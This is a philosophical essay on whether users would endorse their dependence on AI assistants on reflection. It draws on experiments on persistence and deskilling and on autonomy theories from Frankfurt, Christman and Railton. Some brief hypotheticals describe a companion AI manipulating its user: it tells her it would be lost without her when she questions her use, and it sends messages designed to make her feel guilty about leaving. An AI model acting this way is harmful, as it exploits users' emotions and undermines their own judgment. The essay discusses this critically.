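People may also lose the willingness to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 online participants in the United States. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some of the participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for the others.

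Part of this gap may have come from how the researchers excluded people who couldn't do fractions. The AI had helped some weak participants through the early problems, so they stayed in the study while similar people in the other group were excluded. The second experiment fixed this with a test at the start. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% (p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the groups differed on both measures, with 76% against 89% of questions solved and 8% against 1% skipped.

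In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using the assistant mainly to get answers. Those participants solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Again, the participants chose how to use the assistant.

People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so these experiments show poorer work when help is withdrawn rather than a lost skill. Some of the difference may be because the AI group missed practice that the other group had. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. That is plausible, but they tested people immediately, and the effect could have disappeared within hours. Participants also had no financial reason to keep trying.

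A much more famous study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Kosmyna and colleagues, is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while sensors recorded electrical activity in their brains. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and many of them couldn't quote from an essay they had just finished. Only 18 people came back for a last session, in which the groups swapped and ChatGPT users had to write without help. Liu and colleagues cite the study as an example of research limited to small samples, and critics have questioned its analysis of the brain recordings. Even if the recordings are sound, people who do less of the work will show less of the brain activity that goes with it, and this doesn't show that they have lost the ability to do the work themselves. At most, the last session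 shows that a handful of people did poorer work without help.

### Accepting wrong answers

In other experiments, people keep the AI's help, but it is sometimes wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that when the AI gave faulty reasoning, participants accepted it 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* adds that accuracy fell to about 31% with faulty advice, and that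 having the chatbot made people more confident even when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which may be a little harsh. Accepting an answer from a source that is usually right is often sensible, and most people do it with calculators. The puzzles are also designed to trick people. The experiments don't show that anyone lost a skill, since many participants would have got these puzzles wrong alone.

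The rise in confidence is more troubling, because it resembles what Thamus predicted. A person deciding whether she minds relying on AI needs to know roughly how well she does with and without it. If using AI makes her surer of her wrong answers, she may approve of relying on it because she overestimates how well she does with it.

### Which losses people would mind

People would mind some of the losses in these experiments more than others, and some not at all. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell them apart. It counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her, or to act on her values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars, but has GPS, has lost a skill without being disempowered.

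The test of endorsement on reflection should treat skills differently if reflection itself depends on them. A sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still judge, as well as she ever could, whether she minds. But someone who has lost the ability to tell a good argument from a bad one, or to work out what she wants without being told, would have to use that same impaired ability to judge the loss, so if she says she doesn't mind, her answer may itself be a result of it.

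It is hard to tell which lost skills matter, because almost any skill can help someone act on her values, and some people value a skill for its own sake. A sailor who loves navigating by the stars would mind losing that ability a great deal, even if she had GPS. The same skill can also be essential to one person and trivial to another, depending on what they use it for.

The invented programmer probably wouldn't mind forgetting the exact form of a command, since she can look it up or ask the assistant. Losing the ability to find faults matters more. She checks that the code runs, but code that runs can still charge customers twice, and if she is responsible for what it does, she needs to be able to spot such errors. Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap in this ability. Someone who only wants a script to rename her holiday photographs has much less reason to mind losing it, because she can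 check the result by looking at the photographs, without understanding the script.

On this view, the programmer could endorse most of her reliance on AI and still object to part of it. She might accept losing the ability to find faults if a colleague or a good set of tests could reliably find them instead. Her acceptance would then depend on that check being available, as Otto's memory depends on his notebook.

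The man who has an assistant write all his family messages raises a different problem, which the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Following Aristotle, she holds that people become good partly through practice. They learn to notice what someone needs, and to respond in the right way at the right time, by doing so repeatedly and often badly. If a machine does these things for them, they may never develop the skill, or may lose it. One of her examples is the care of the sick and elderly, which robots might take over from their families.

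Writing to a bereaved brother is practice of this kind, because the man has to think about what his brother has lost and what he could bear to read. If he asks an AI for three warm sentences and sends them, he skips that thinking and misses the practice, even though the sentences may be better than anything he would have written.

Vallor's worry therefore covers more than the distinction Sharma and colleagues draw. They ask whether a person's beliefs, judgments and actions in a given situation are accurate and truly the person's own. The assistant's letter may pass that test if it expresses exactly what the man feels. Vallor would still ask what he will be like after ten years of such letters, when his daughter rings in tears and he has no time to consult anyone.

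People have bought cards with printed verses and copied letters out of etiquette books for generations, apparently without losing their capacity for sympathy. This is a good reason not to worry about the occasional AI-written birthday message, but a weaker one when a man delegates all his personal messages, including replies to his daughter. Vallor accepts that technology can also improve moral skills, and a man who never knew what to write might learn from a few good drafts. None of the experiments above tested for effects like these, so moral deskilling by AI assistants remains a plausible prediction with little evidence.

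Still, many people in his position would probably mind. He presumably writes to his family because he cares about them, and being able to respond to them is a large part of caring. He may be content to lose the knack of writing birthday greetings if he finds them a chore, but he seems less likely to accept no longer knowing what to say to his daughter.

### Skills nobody knows they will need

People often can't tell which skills they will need, though all this assumes they can. The US Naval Academy, for example, stopped requiring celestial navigation, then brought it back in 2015, partly for fear that an enemy could interfere with GPS. If a navy can misjudge which navigation skills it needs, a sixteen-year-old can misjudge how useful algebra will be.

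The objection is correct, but it can't mean that people should keep every skill, because time spent on the stars is taken from something else. Uncertainty is still a reason to pay more attention to how hard a skill would be to recover. An experienced programmer who has grown rusty can usually get much of her ability back with practice. Someone who never learned has to start from the beginning, possibly when she has a job and children. Other things being equal, then, students' failure to learn at the Turkish school is more worrying than a similar decline among adults who once knew the material.

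It also matters whether other people keep the skill. A ship needs only one officer who can use a sextant, and a society can let most people forget a skill as long as enough others keep it. But AI assistants affect many skills in many people at once, and each person may assume that somebody else is keeping the skill. Present data would give little warning if too few people were. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use are much better evidence of how people apply skills they already have than of whether new people are acquiring them.

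If people can't predict which skills they will need, the ability to learn new ones becomes more valuable, and so does the patience to keep going when learning is hard. So if the small effects on persistence that Liu and colleagues found turned out to last, they would matter more than any result about fractions. A student who has never struggled through an essay alone may sincerely say that she doesn't mind her present habits, because she has nothing to compare them with, whereas an adult who has lost a skill can remember having it.

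## Endorsement by the person as she now is

The simplest way to find out whether someone endorses her reliance on AI is to consider her with the knowledge and values she has today. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of what her endorsement would consist of. Gary Watson's *Free Will* (1982) reprints that essay alongside his criticism of it.

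### Three addicts

Frankfurt calls desires to do things, such as taking a drug or finishing a piece of work, first-order desires. A person usually has several at once, and Frankfurt uses "will" for the one that moves her to act. People also have higher-order desires, which are about their own desires. Some of these have nothing to do with the will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but who doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt focuses on the higher-order desires in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her. He thinks that only a being with desires of this kind is a person.

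He then compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. He has sided against the craving, so he can sensibly say it moves him against his will. The wanton addict follows whichever desire is strongest. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never asks himself whether he wants to want it. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

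Frankfurt says the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he approved of it. But the addict takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he wants the craving to move him. So on Frankfurt's account, a person's endorsement can make a dependence her own without making it easier to end.

Her endorsement also doesn't excuse whoever made her dependent. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that someone else deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. The addict and that person may then both be fully responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same light are each fully responsible for its coming on. Frankfurt's argument therefore wouldn't support a company that claimed its customers' happiness with their dependence cleared it of responsibility.

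Gerald Dworkin defends a related view in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), where he treats autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of one's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* classes both theories as "procedural", meaning that what matters is how a person arrives at her preferences, and no preference is ruled out for its content. But Dworkin requires more reflection than Frankfurt, who counts higher-order desires even when people form them capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. Anthropic's phrase "on reflection" is therefore closer to Dworkin's view.

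### What the account says about AI users

The invented programmer passes this test because she wants to use her assistant and, if asked, would be happy to have that desire. The man who has an assistant write to his family also passes if he is content to be someone who does this. The woman with the companion passes because, even if she is addicted to it, she is a willing addict.

Frankfurt's account reaches a different result only for people who wish they were different. The Reddit users who kept deleting and reinstalling an app look like unwilling addicts, and their use fails his test. Someone who wants to be rid of her AI companion on Sunday but is glad of it on Tuesday is harder to classify. Frankfurt says that a person whose higher-order desires conflict in this way may have no settled preference about which of her desires she acts on, and that in severe cases she becomes a bystander to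 her own conduct.

Most users, though, have probably never considered whether they endorse their desire to use AI. In Frankfurt's terms, they are wanton about this desire, neither endorsing nor rejecting it. The test therefore has to be whether they would endorse it if they thought about it.

On this account, dependence is acceptable if the people who depend on the AI would be content with it, whatever they lose through it and however they came to be content. This may be the account's main attraction for people who dislike being overruled. But the account relies heavily on higher-order desires, and critics have asked why these should decide anything.

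### Why one desire should speak for a person

Watson objects that a higher-order desire is just another desire. If a man wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it, he has two conflicting desires, and it isn't obvious why the second should count as what he really wants. He may not care which of them prevails. Adding a third desire, to be moved by the second, raises the same question about the third, and so on without end.

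Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He replies that once a person commits herself decisively to one of her desires, there is no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary if it just means refusing to consider desires of a still higher order. If it means something more, then her endorsement comes from the commitment, and people can commit themselves directly to a course of action without having desires about their desires.

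Frankfurt later appealed instead to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This stops the regress, because a person can be satisfied without a further desire. But it is an awkward standard for a product meant to soothe people, because a companion app that worked well enough would remove the restlessness, along with any sign that something was wrong.

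Watson's solution is to distinguish wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making for a good life. She can question any of them, but only by relying on other values, so she can't step back from all of them at once. This gives values an authority that mere desires lack. Watson's account also seems closer to how people think. When the man considers whether to write to his bereaved brother himself, he is more likely to ask what he owes his brother than which of his desires he would like to win.

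Watson adds that some desires affect a person's judgment while they last. The woman might say at midnight that talking to her companion is the best part of her life, and at breakfast that she wishes she had gone to bed. If she also holds the breakfast view before she opens the app, Watson's account gives a reason to go by that view rather than the one she would give if the app asked her at midnight.

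### Implanted approval

Suppose that a hypnotist gives a woman a desire to talk to a chatbot every night, a wish to have this desire, and values that support it. She now has the same desires and values as someone who came to them by herself, so Frankfurt has to say that she endorses her conversations as fully as that person would. But most people would say that the hypnotist is running her life. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), among other works, responds by making autonomy depend on a person's history as well as her present state of mind.

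Watson's account has the same problem. He asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to enjoy the lives it assigns them, might have the higher-order desires that Frankfurt requires. He admits in a footnote that the point applies equally to his own essay, since the state could condition people's values too.

Frankfurt can reply that nobody chooses the influences that first form her. Parents and teachers give children values long before the children can assess them, and Frankfurt sees nothing incoherent in other people being responsible for someone's having the will she wants. If upbringing doesn't make her values any less her own, it is hard to see why hypnosis should. To meet this serious challenge, a critic needs to do more than point out that hypnosis is creepy. She needs to say which influences undermine autonomy and which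 help to form a person, a distinction that the encyclopedia's entry *Personal Autonomy* calls "extremely elusive".

### Christman's historical condition

John Christman lets the person herself decide whether a desire is authentically hers. In his 1991 version, it is hers if she didn't resist its development while she was attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she now reflected critically on how she came to have it. Alienation here means judging the desire negatively or having a negative emotional reaction to it. She also has to be competent to reflect and to act on her conclusions, and nothing may distort her reflection.

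This lets Christman distinguish upbringing from hypnosis without a list of forbidden influences. Someone who thinks about how her parents taught her to be honest will probably go on valuing honesty. If she discovered that a hypnotist had given her a craving, she would probably be horrified. If she wasn't, even after thinking about it at length, Christman would count the craving as hers.

Christman's condition is weaker than endorsement, because people can fail to approve of something without being alienated from it. The programmer might look back on how she came to rely on her assistant and feel indifferent. She would then fail a test that required her to approve of the reliance, but pass one that required only that she not reject it. For most tools, the weaker test seems more sensible, since hardly anyone has positive feelings about a spell-checker. Of the accounts that start with the person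 as she is, Christman's comes closest to what people seem to mean when they worry about dependence that users would reject on reflection.

Christman's account also explains why it matters if a user learns that her app's makers tried thousands of variants to bring her back. On Frankfurt's account, this discovery changes nothing unless it changes her desires. If it disgusted her, Christman would treat her disgust as evidence that her desire to use the app had never been fully her own, even if she had been perfectly happy an hour earlier. For him, a negative feeling is enough, even if she still judges the habit harmless.

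It is also unclear how much she has to know about the app before her reaction counts, and requiring more knowledge moves the test towards an imagined, better-informed self. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, considers the worry that autonomy may require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, and that reflecting on a commitment can disturb it. A husband who spent a month investigating why he fell in love with his wife might end up loving her less, without having discovered anything bad. So someone who stops liking something after thinking about it hasn't necessarily found out what she really wanted.

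### When reflection is distorted

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Benson objects to Christman with the example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well at college and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. Benson argues that she has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquiring them. Christman's test would then count her desires as her own, which seems wrong to Benson.

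Christman could reply that something has distorted her reflection, but he would have to say what counts as distortion. If he means that her reflection isn't autonomous, he is using the idea he set out to explain. If he means that it leads her to approve of something bad for her, he is testing whether that thing is good for her rather than whether she approves of it.

To avoid circular reasoning, we need to be able to recognise that a person's judgement is distorted without relying on her conclusion. Some cases are easy. People who are drunk, exhausted, frightened or craving something reason badly about train timetables as well as about their own lives, so we have grounds for discounting their decisions whatever they decide.

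Another sign of distortion is that the AI is helping the person evaluate her use of it. If the woman asks her companion whether she talks to it too much, and it answers that it would be lost without her, her conclusion is suspect whether she keeps the app or deletes it out of irritation. Inconsistency is also a sign. If she would be alarmed to learn that a friend was getting the same messages from a boyfriend, and she can't point to any difference that matters to her, she has probably failed to apply her own standards to her own case.

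None of this depends on whether companion apps are good for people, but it won't always support their critics. Benson's student may be sober and rested, with nobody trying to sell her anything. If she would never think less of a friend for her looks, she fails the consistency check. If she sincerely believes that everyone's worth depends on their looks, she passes, and Christman should probably accept that the desire is her own. Calling her reflection distorted would then only be a way of disagreeing with her, and it seems more honest to say that she has thought about it and is wrong.

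### The deferential wife

Thomas Hill's *Servility and self-respect* (2012, first published in 1973) raises the problem in a starker form. Hill describes a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and willingly moves to another city for his job. She tends not to form interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is glad and proud to serve him. Something about such servility seems morally defective to Hill, but if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain.

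We can assume that nobody threatens her and that she has somewhere else to go. She endorses her deference wholeheartedly on Frankfurt's account, and she may well pass Christman's test too. Garnett argues in *Ghost-Written Lives* that any theory that finds a person's true self in the structure or history of her attitudes must allow that deference can be part of that self, because people can build their deepest values around almost anything.

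Some philosophers accept the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marilyn Friedman, who holds that even a woman who stays with an abusive husband can be autonomous, if staying reflects what she most deeply cares about. Friedman adds that choices made under coercion are a less reliable guide to what someone cares about, and that such a woman is less autonomous than one who rejects the norms that keep her there. The same entry describes Uma Narayan's work on the Sufi Pirzadi, women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know this limits their education and mobility, but they also see advantages in it, including their standing among other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating women like these as dupes. Anyone who dismisses their endorsement claims to understand their lives better than they do, and people who make such claims have often been wrong.

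Others think that some dependence is objectionable even when the dependent person endorses it. Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, says that the servile person either doesn't know that she is other people's equal or doesn't value her equality as much as she should. Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, reports that Hill thinks this violates a duty to oneself. Some people doubt that there are such duties, since a person who owed something only to herself could presumably release herself from it. But Hill's objection could hold even without such a duty, because a person can be wrong about her own standing without having a duty to be right about it.

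Garnett thinks the problem is how the wife makes her daily choices. She treats the fact that her husband wants something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A robber with a gun gives his victim the same kind of reason, but the wife complies without being threatened. Garnett concludes that she is "autonomously nonautonomous": she freely chose a life of following someone else's will. He compares her to a woman who has always dreamt of serving in the army, enlists in wartime, and then can't leave her post.

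Trusting an expert is different, on Garnett's view. A patient who follows his doctor's prescription is relying on her judgment about his health. If he discovered that she had a grudge against him and had prescribed the wrong medicine on purpose, he would take the one she secretly thought best. The programmer likewise relies on an assistant's judgment about code, and the man on its judgment about what to write, so Garnett's argument doesn't apply to them as it stands, though he allows that deferring to someone's judgment can also undermine autonomy. The woman who stays up late because her companion says it wants her to is a more difficult case. If she is worried about its feelings, Garnett would presumably call this care, however misplaced, because she is concerned with its interests. If its saying so is enough for her, she is deferring to it, or perhaps to the company that wrote its lines.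 (Whether a company can dominate customers whom it treats well, as a kind master dominates his slaves, is a separate matter.)

### A vow of obedience

A nun might take a vow of obedience at thirty and keep it gladly for forty years, doing many things only because her superior asks. By Garnett's reasoning, she has freely chosen to have less self-rule than she would have had outside the convent. But I suspect few people would find her as troubling as the deferential wife, even if they don't share her religion, which suggests that obedience isn't the whole problem.

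The nun may seldom question her vow and may now be psychologically unable to give it up, but this needn't count against her. According to a review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks some commitments define people so completely that it would be "unrealistic" to require an ability to reject them. His test is whether sustained reflection would alienate her from her life.

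The nun also had convictions before she took the vow, and she can use them to judge the convent. She can explain what she thinks obedience is for and which orders she would refuse, so her approval rests on more than her superior's opinion. The wife has few ideals apart from her husband's. If she asks herself whether a woman ought to live as she does, she may arrive at his view, and then an outsider learns from her approval only that he approves. This is a reason to give the nun's endorsement more weight than the wife's, and we can accept it without deciding whether convents or traditional marriages are good.

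Most reliance on AI leaves people with many convictions of their own. Someone who lets an assistant do her tax return can still judge the arrangement by everything else she cares about. The man who delegates his family messages can too, at first. But suppose he has also spent years asking the assistant what a good father would do, and it has always told him that a good father sends a prompt and thoughtful reply. He may then be as content as the deferential wife, for much the same reason.

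## Endorsement by a fully informed self

The man who delegates his family messages might also be content only because he doesn't know the effects of doing so. Suppose his daughter realised a year ago that an AI writes his replies, and has told him nothing important since. He thinks they are getting on well. His approval is sincere and would meet Frankfurt's condition. It would also meet Christman's if nothing about how he came to use the assistant troubles him. But he would probably withdraw it as soon as he found out about his daughter.

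Some philosophers judge what is good for a person by what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Loeb (1995) traces these full-information theories to two intuitions. The first is that what is good for a person must have something to do with what motivates her. The second is that what would motivate her if she were well informed is a better guide to her good than what motivates her now.

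### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt describes a procedure he calls cognitive psychotherapy, which corrects desires that rest on ignorance. The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at a suitable moment. A smoker, for example, might picture a diseased lung each time he reaches for the packet. Brandt calls the desire to smoke rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational otherwise. He proposes that philosophers could replace the word "good" with "rationally desired" without losing anything they need.

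Brandt's term "cognitive psychotherapy" is misleading, Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, because Brandt leaves out much of what real therapists do. He wants only facts and logic to change a person's desires, so he excludes an adviser's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. He thinks any of these could bring in somebody else's values.

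According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt requires the person to draw only on what the science of her day accepts and on other facts for which there is public evidence. Someone who took up a companion app in 2023 couldn't have known what Kirk and colleagues would find about a month of friendly conversation, so her desire for the app might have gone from rational to irrational since then.

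The theory has an awkward result for dependence. Brandt accepts that some desires are so firmly learned in childhood that no amount of information would change them, and his definition counts these as rational. Sennett objects that this makes an alcoholic's desire to drink rational even after he has lost his family, job and friends, as long as he fully appreciates these losses and still wants to drink. It would be more natural to say that facts don't affect such a desire, and that it is neither rational nor irrational.

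Likewise, a woman's attachment to her AI companion passes Brandt's test if it persists after everything she learns about the app, even if she wishes she weren't attached.

### Railton's adviser

Peter Railton gets round this difficulty by treating the informed person as an adviser. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton starts from the observation that people's wants often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of thought, as they discover in hindsight. He then imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. The result is A+. Put simply, the formula is:

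Something is good for a person if and only if a fully informed version of that person would want the person to want it, supposing the informed version were going to be in the person's place.

Railton's test depends on what A+ would want A to want, so an addict's desire can fail it even if the desire would survive Brandt's. A+ may know that A craves a drink and that information would not cure him, and still want A to be free of the craving.

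Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk, partly because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell this from how he feels, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids, and how quickly they would help with both the dehydration and the homesickness. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Tad, another traveller in the same state, happens to want them already, and he recovers while Lonnie stays listless. Railton points out that believing milk was good for him wouldn't have made Lonnie feel better.

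On this view, the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because of Lonnie-Plus's opinion. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would give that advice.

It matters that A+ advises A rather than reporting what he wants for himself. Railton notes that A+ wouldn't want more information, because he already has it all. Similarly, a programmer who knew everything could write perfect code unaided, so she would have no use for an assistant. If the standard were what she wanted for herself, almost every tool would fail it. But if she imagined having only her ordinary knowledge and a deadline on Friday, she might be very glad of the help.

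Railton is defining what is good for a person, which is not obviously the same as what they would endorse. On his account, if the gambler's informed self would want him to keep gambling, gambling is good for him. Railton accepts that some people may be made in such a way that they need rather unappealing things to flourish. Those who think gambling is ruining the man, whatever he wants, will reject this as a theory of what is good for him, but they can still use the formula to work out what he would endorse if he knew the facts.

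### The letter-writer's facts

To apply Railton's formula to the man and his family messages, his informed self would need to know at least the following:

- His skills: whether he could still write to his bereaved brother without help, whether he would know what to say if his daughter rang in tears, and how quickly he could recover either ability.
- His family: whether they know about the assistant, what they would think if they found out, and whether they confide in him more or less than before.
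- The alternatives: whether he would otherwise write clumsy letters, telephone, or send nothing at all, and what he does with the time he saves.
- The messages: whether they express things he means, and who else can read them.

In some versions of the story, these facts are enough to answer the question. If he used to send nothing, and his family know about the assistant, joke about it and are happy to hear from him, his informed self would almost certainly approve. It would almost certainly disapprove if his daughter has stopped confiding in him because of the assistant, since he sends the messages to stay close to her. Both cases are clear because we know what he wants from the messages and whether he is getting it.

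But suppose the man knows that the AI's letters comfort his brother more than his own would, that his brother will never find out an AI wrote them, and that his own skills will fade only slightly. He might conclude that the letters serve their purpose. Or he might think he owes his brother an hour spent thinking about him, which no assistant can do on his behalf. More information about his brother's feelings won't decide between these views, because they differ over what a letter of condolence is for.

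Railton has a partial answer, because he doesn't assume that the same things are good for everyone. One man's informed self might approve of the letters while another's might not, and each could be right about what is good for that man. If a man's informed self found several options equally appealing, they would be equally good for him.

A greater problem is that there may be no fact about what his informed self would want. Railton suggests two reasons to think there might be one. First, people can often say how one new belief would change a desire. For example, Lonnie would stop wanting to act on his craving if he learned what milk would do to him. A long series of such changes might lead to A+. Second, people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so fixing everything A+ believes might largely fix what he wants. Railton admits that both arguments depend on a "big if". The first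 works only if the order in which a person learns things doesn't affect what they end up wanting.

The order in which the letter-writer learns these facts could easily change his reaction. If he first hears how much the letter moved his brother, he may feel proud of the arrangement and give little thought to his fading skills. If he learns about his skills first, the news about his brother may make him feel like a fraud.

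### How the facts are put

Velleman raises a related objection to Brandt. A person can represent the same fact in many ways, and these can affect their desires differently. If so, there may be no single answer to what someone would want after facing the facts, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

For example, someone could tell the letter-writer that the assistant saves him three hours a month, or that he has hardly thought about his brother since the funeral, and both could be true. Brandt's ban on evaluative language doesn't help much in choosing between these statements, because neither contains any. Vividness doesn't settle the choice either, since the man could vividly picture his brother alone at the kitchen table, or himself playing with his grandson in the time he has saved. Telling him everything in every possible way would still leave open what he should hear first and how long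 he should dwell on it.

The effect of wording seems to me a bigger practical problem for full-information theories than the more famous objections, because anyone who informs a user has to choose some words. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about one more person fell into the dependency profile for every 23 who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one. A company could say, with roughly equal accuracy, that the friendliness made no difference to whether 22 out of 23 users fell into that profile. A user deciding whether to keep her AI companion might well react differently to the two statements.

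Velleman's point still allows facts to settle some cases. It would be hard to describe the daughter's withdrawal accurately and leave her father content. There is good reason to take a person's verdict seriously if she would reach it under any fair description of the facts, but a verdict that changes with the wording is probably a result of the wording.

### Comparing lives from within

Two papers from the mid-1990s argue that the fully informed adviser couldn't do the job at all. They are Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Their arguments differ in detail, but both follow roughly this line:

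1. To say which of several lives is best for a person, an adviser has to know what each of them is like from within.
2. An adviser can know some lives from within only if she lacks knowledge of the others, or lacks the feelings that the others require.
3. So no single adviser can know all the lives in the way needed to compare them.
4. Full-information theories depend on an adviser who can.
5. So these theories can't say which life is best for a person.

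The first premise is plausible for large choices. Rosati mentions choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Each option would change what the person enjoys and cares about, so knowing what she likes now isn't enough. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, contrasts these choices with choosing between peach and licorice ice cream, where the person's tastes would be the same afterwards whichever flavour she ate.

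Defenders of full-information theories can reply that people often judge lives they haven't lived. A mother can tell that prison would be worse for her son than an apprenticeship without having tried either. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by Gwern on the discussion site LessWrong, surveys replies to Sobel, including one from Anton Tupa's 2006 doctoral thesis. Tupa argues that an adviser with enough ordinary factual knowledge could assess a life perfectly without taking up the point of view of the person living it, and he doubts that knowing what something is like tells us much about its value. His argument seems right about prison but is less convincing about religious faith, since a believer may say that an outsider who knows every fact about her life has still missed what makes it worth living.

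The second premise says that these points of view can exclude each other. Norlin borrows Rosati's example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. An adviser would need to be sensitive to other people to appreciate the first life and insensitive to them to appreciate the second. An adviser who could do both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own from which to prefer either.

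Some experiences can depend on ignorance. A nun's peace of mind, for example, may depend on never having seriously imagined another life. Someone can't know what that is like while she remembers twenty other lives. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations full-information theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

#### Living the lives one at a time

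Perhaps the adviser could live each life in turn. According to Gwern's reconstruction, Sobel considers two versions. If she keeps her memories of earlier lives, she never finds out what each new life is like for someone who lacks them. If she loses her memory before each life, she can live it as its owner would, but her judgments may then conflict. For example, she might think convent life is the best there is when she is a nun and a waste when she is an actress.

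Giving all her memories back at the end doesn't obviously solve this. She would remember having been content without alternatives, which is different from being content without them. She would also have to weigh her earlier verdicts, and it isn't clear whose values she should use. A defender could reply that her earlier selves would have agreed if they had really been fully informed, or that there is some correct way to combine their opinions. Gwern lists both replies, but the second has little support without an account of how to combine the opinions.

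A better reply is that the adviser doesn't have to be infallible. Gwern thinks that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, and that any moral theory would struggle to meet that standard. The post also describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell in which an adviser compares lives two at a time and produces a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. People do something similar when they choose between flavours of ice cream or between jobs. If two lives are so different that well-informed versions of a person would disagree about them, neither may be better for her.

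Norlin adds that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal adviser leads to serious difficulties, not that such an adviser is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to theories that require knowledge of everything about a person's options. They might not apply to a theory that requires only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having.

I think Rosati and Sobel show that no one could rank every life open to them from a single informed standpoint. But most questions about reliance are much narrower. The programmer can work without her assistant for a month and see what she thinks, much as the people in the trial by Zhao and colleagues gave up AI for a fortnight. She doesn't need to compare her whole life with a monk's. She would still be the same person, with the same job and mostly the same values.

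The objection is stronger if the reliance has shaped the person. A woman who has talked to an AI companion every night since she was fourteen may have little idea what she would have been like with more human friends, and a month without it might make her miserable without showing her. Someone with many friends would find it equally hard to know what the companion means to her. Even in this case, ordinary facts might be enough to condemn part of the arrangement, for example if the companion sends messages designed to make her feel guilty about leaving.

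### Why anyone should listen to the adviser

Rosati also doubts that the actual person has any reason to care what her informed self thinks. Norlin explains that the informed self may need emotional capacities the person lacks in order to understand all of her options. He compares the result to telling a man who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of him would want it.

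The letter-writer's case shows why this matters for deskilling. His informed self needs plenty of sympathy to understand vividly what his letters mean to his brother. If Vallor is right about moral deskilling, the actual man may have lost some of that sympathy by delegating his letters. His informed self might be horrified by the arrangement, and the actual man might not care when told. His reliance would then fail the test, but it would be hard to claim that the test used only standards he accepts as his own.

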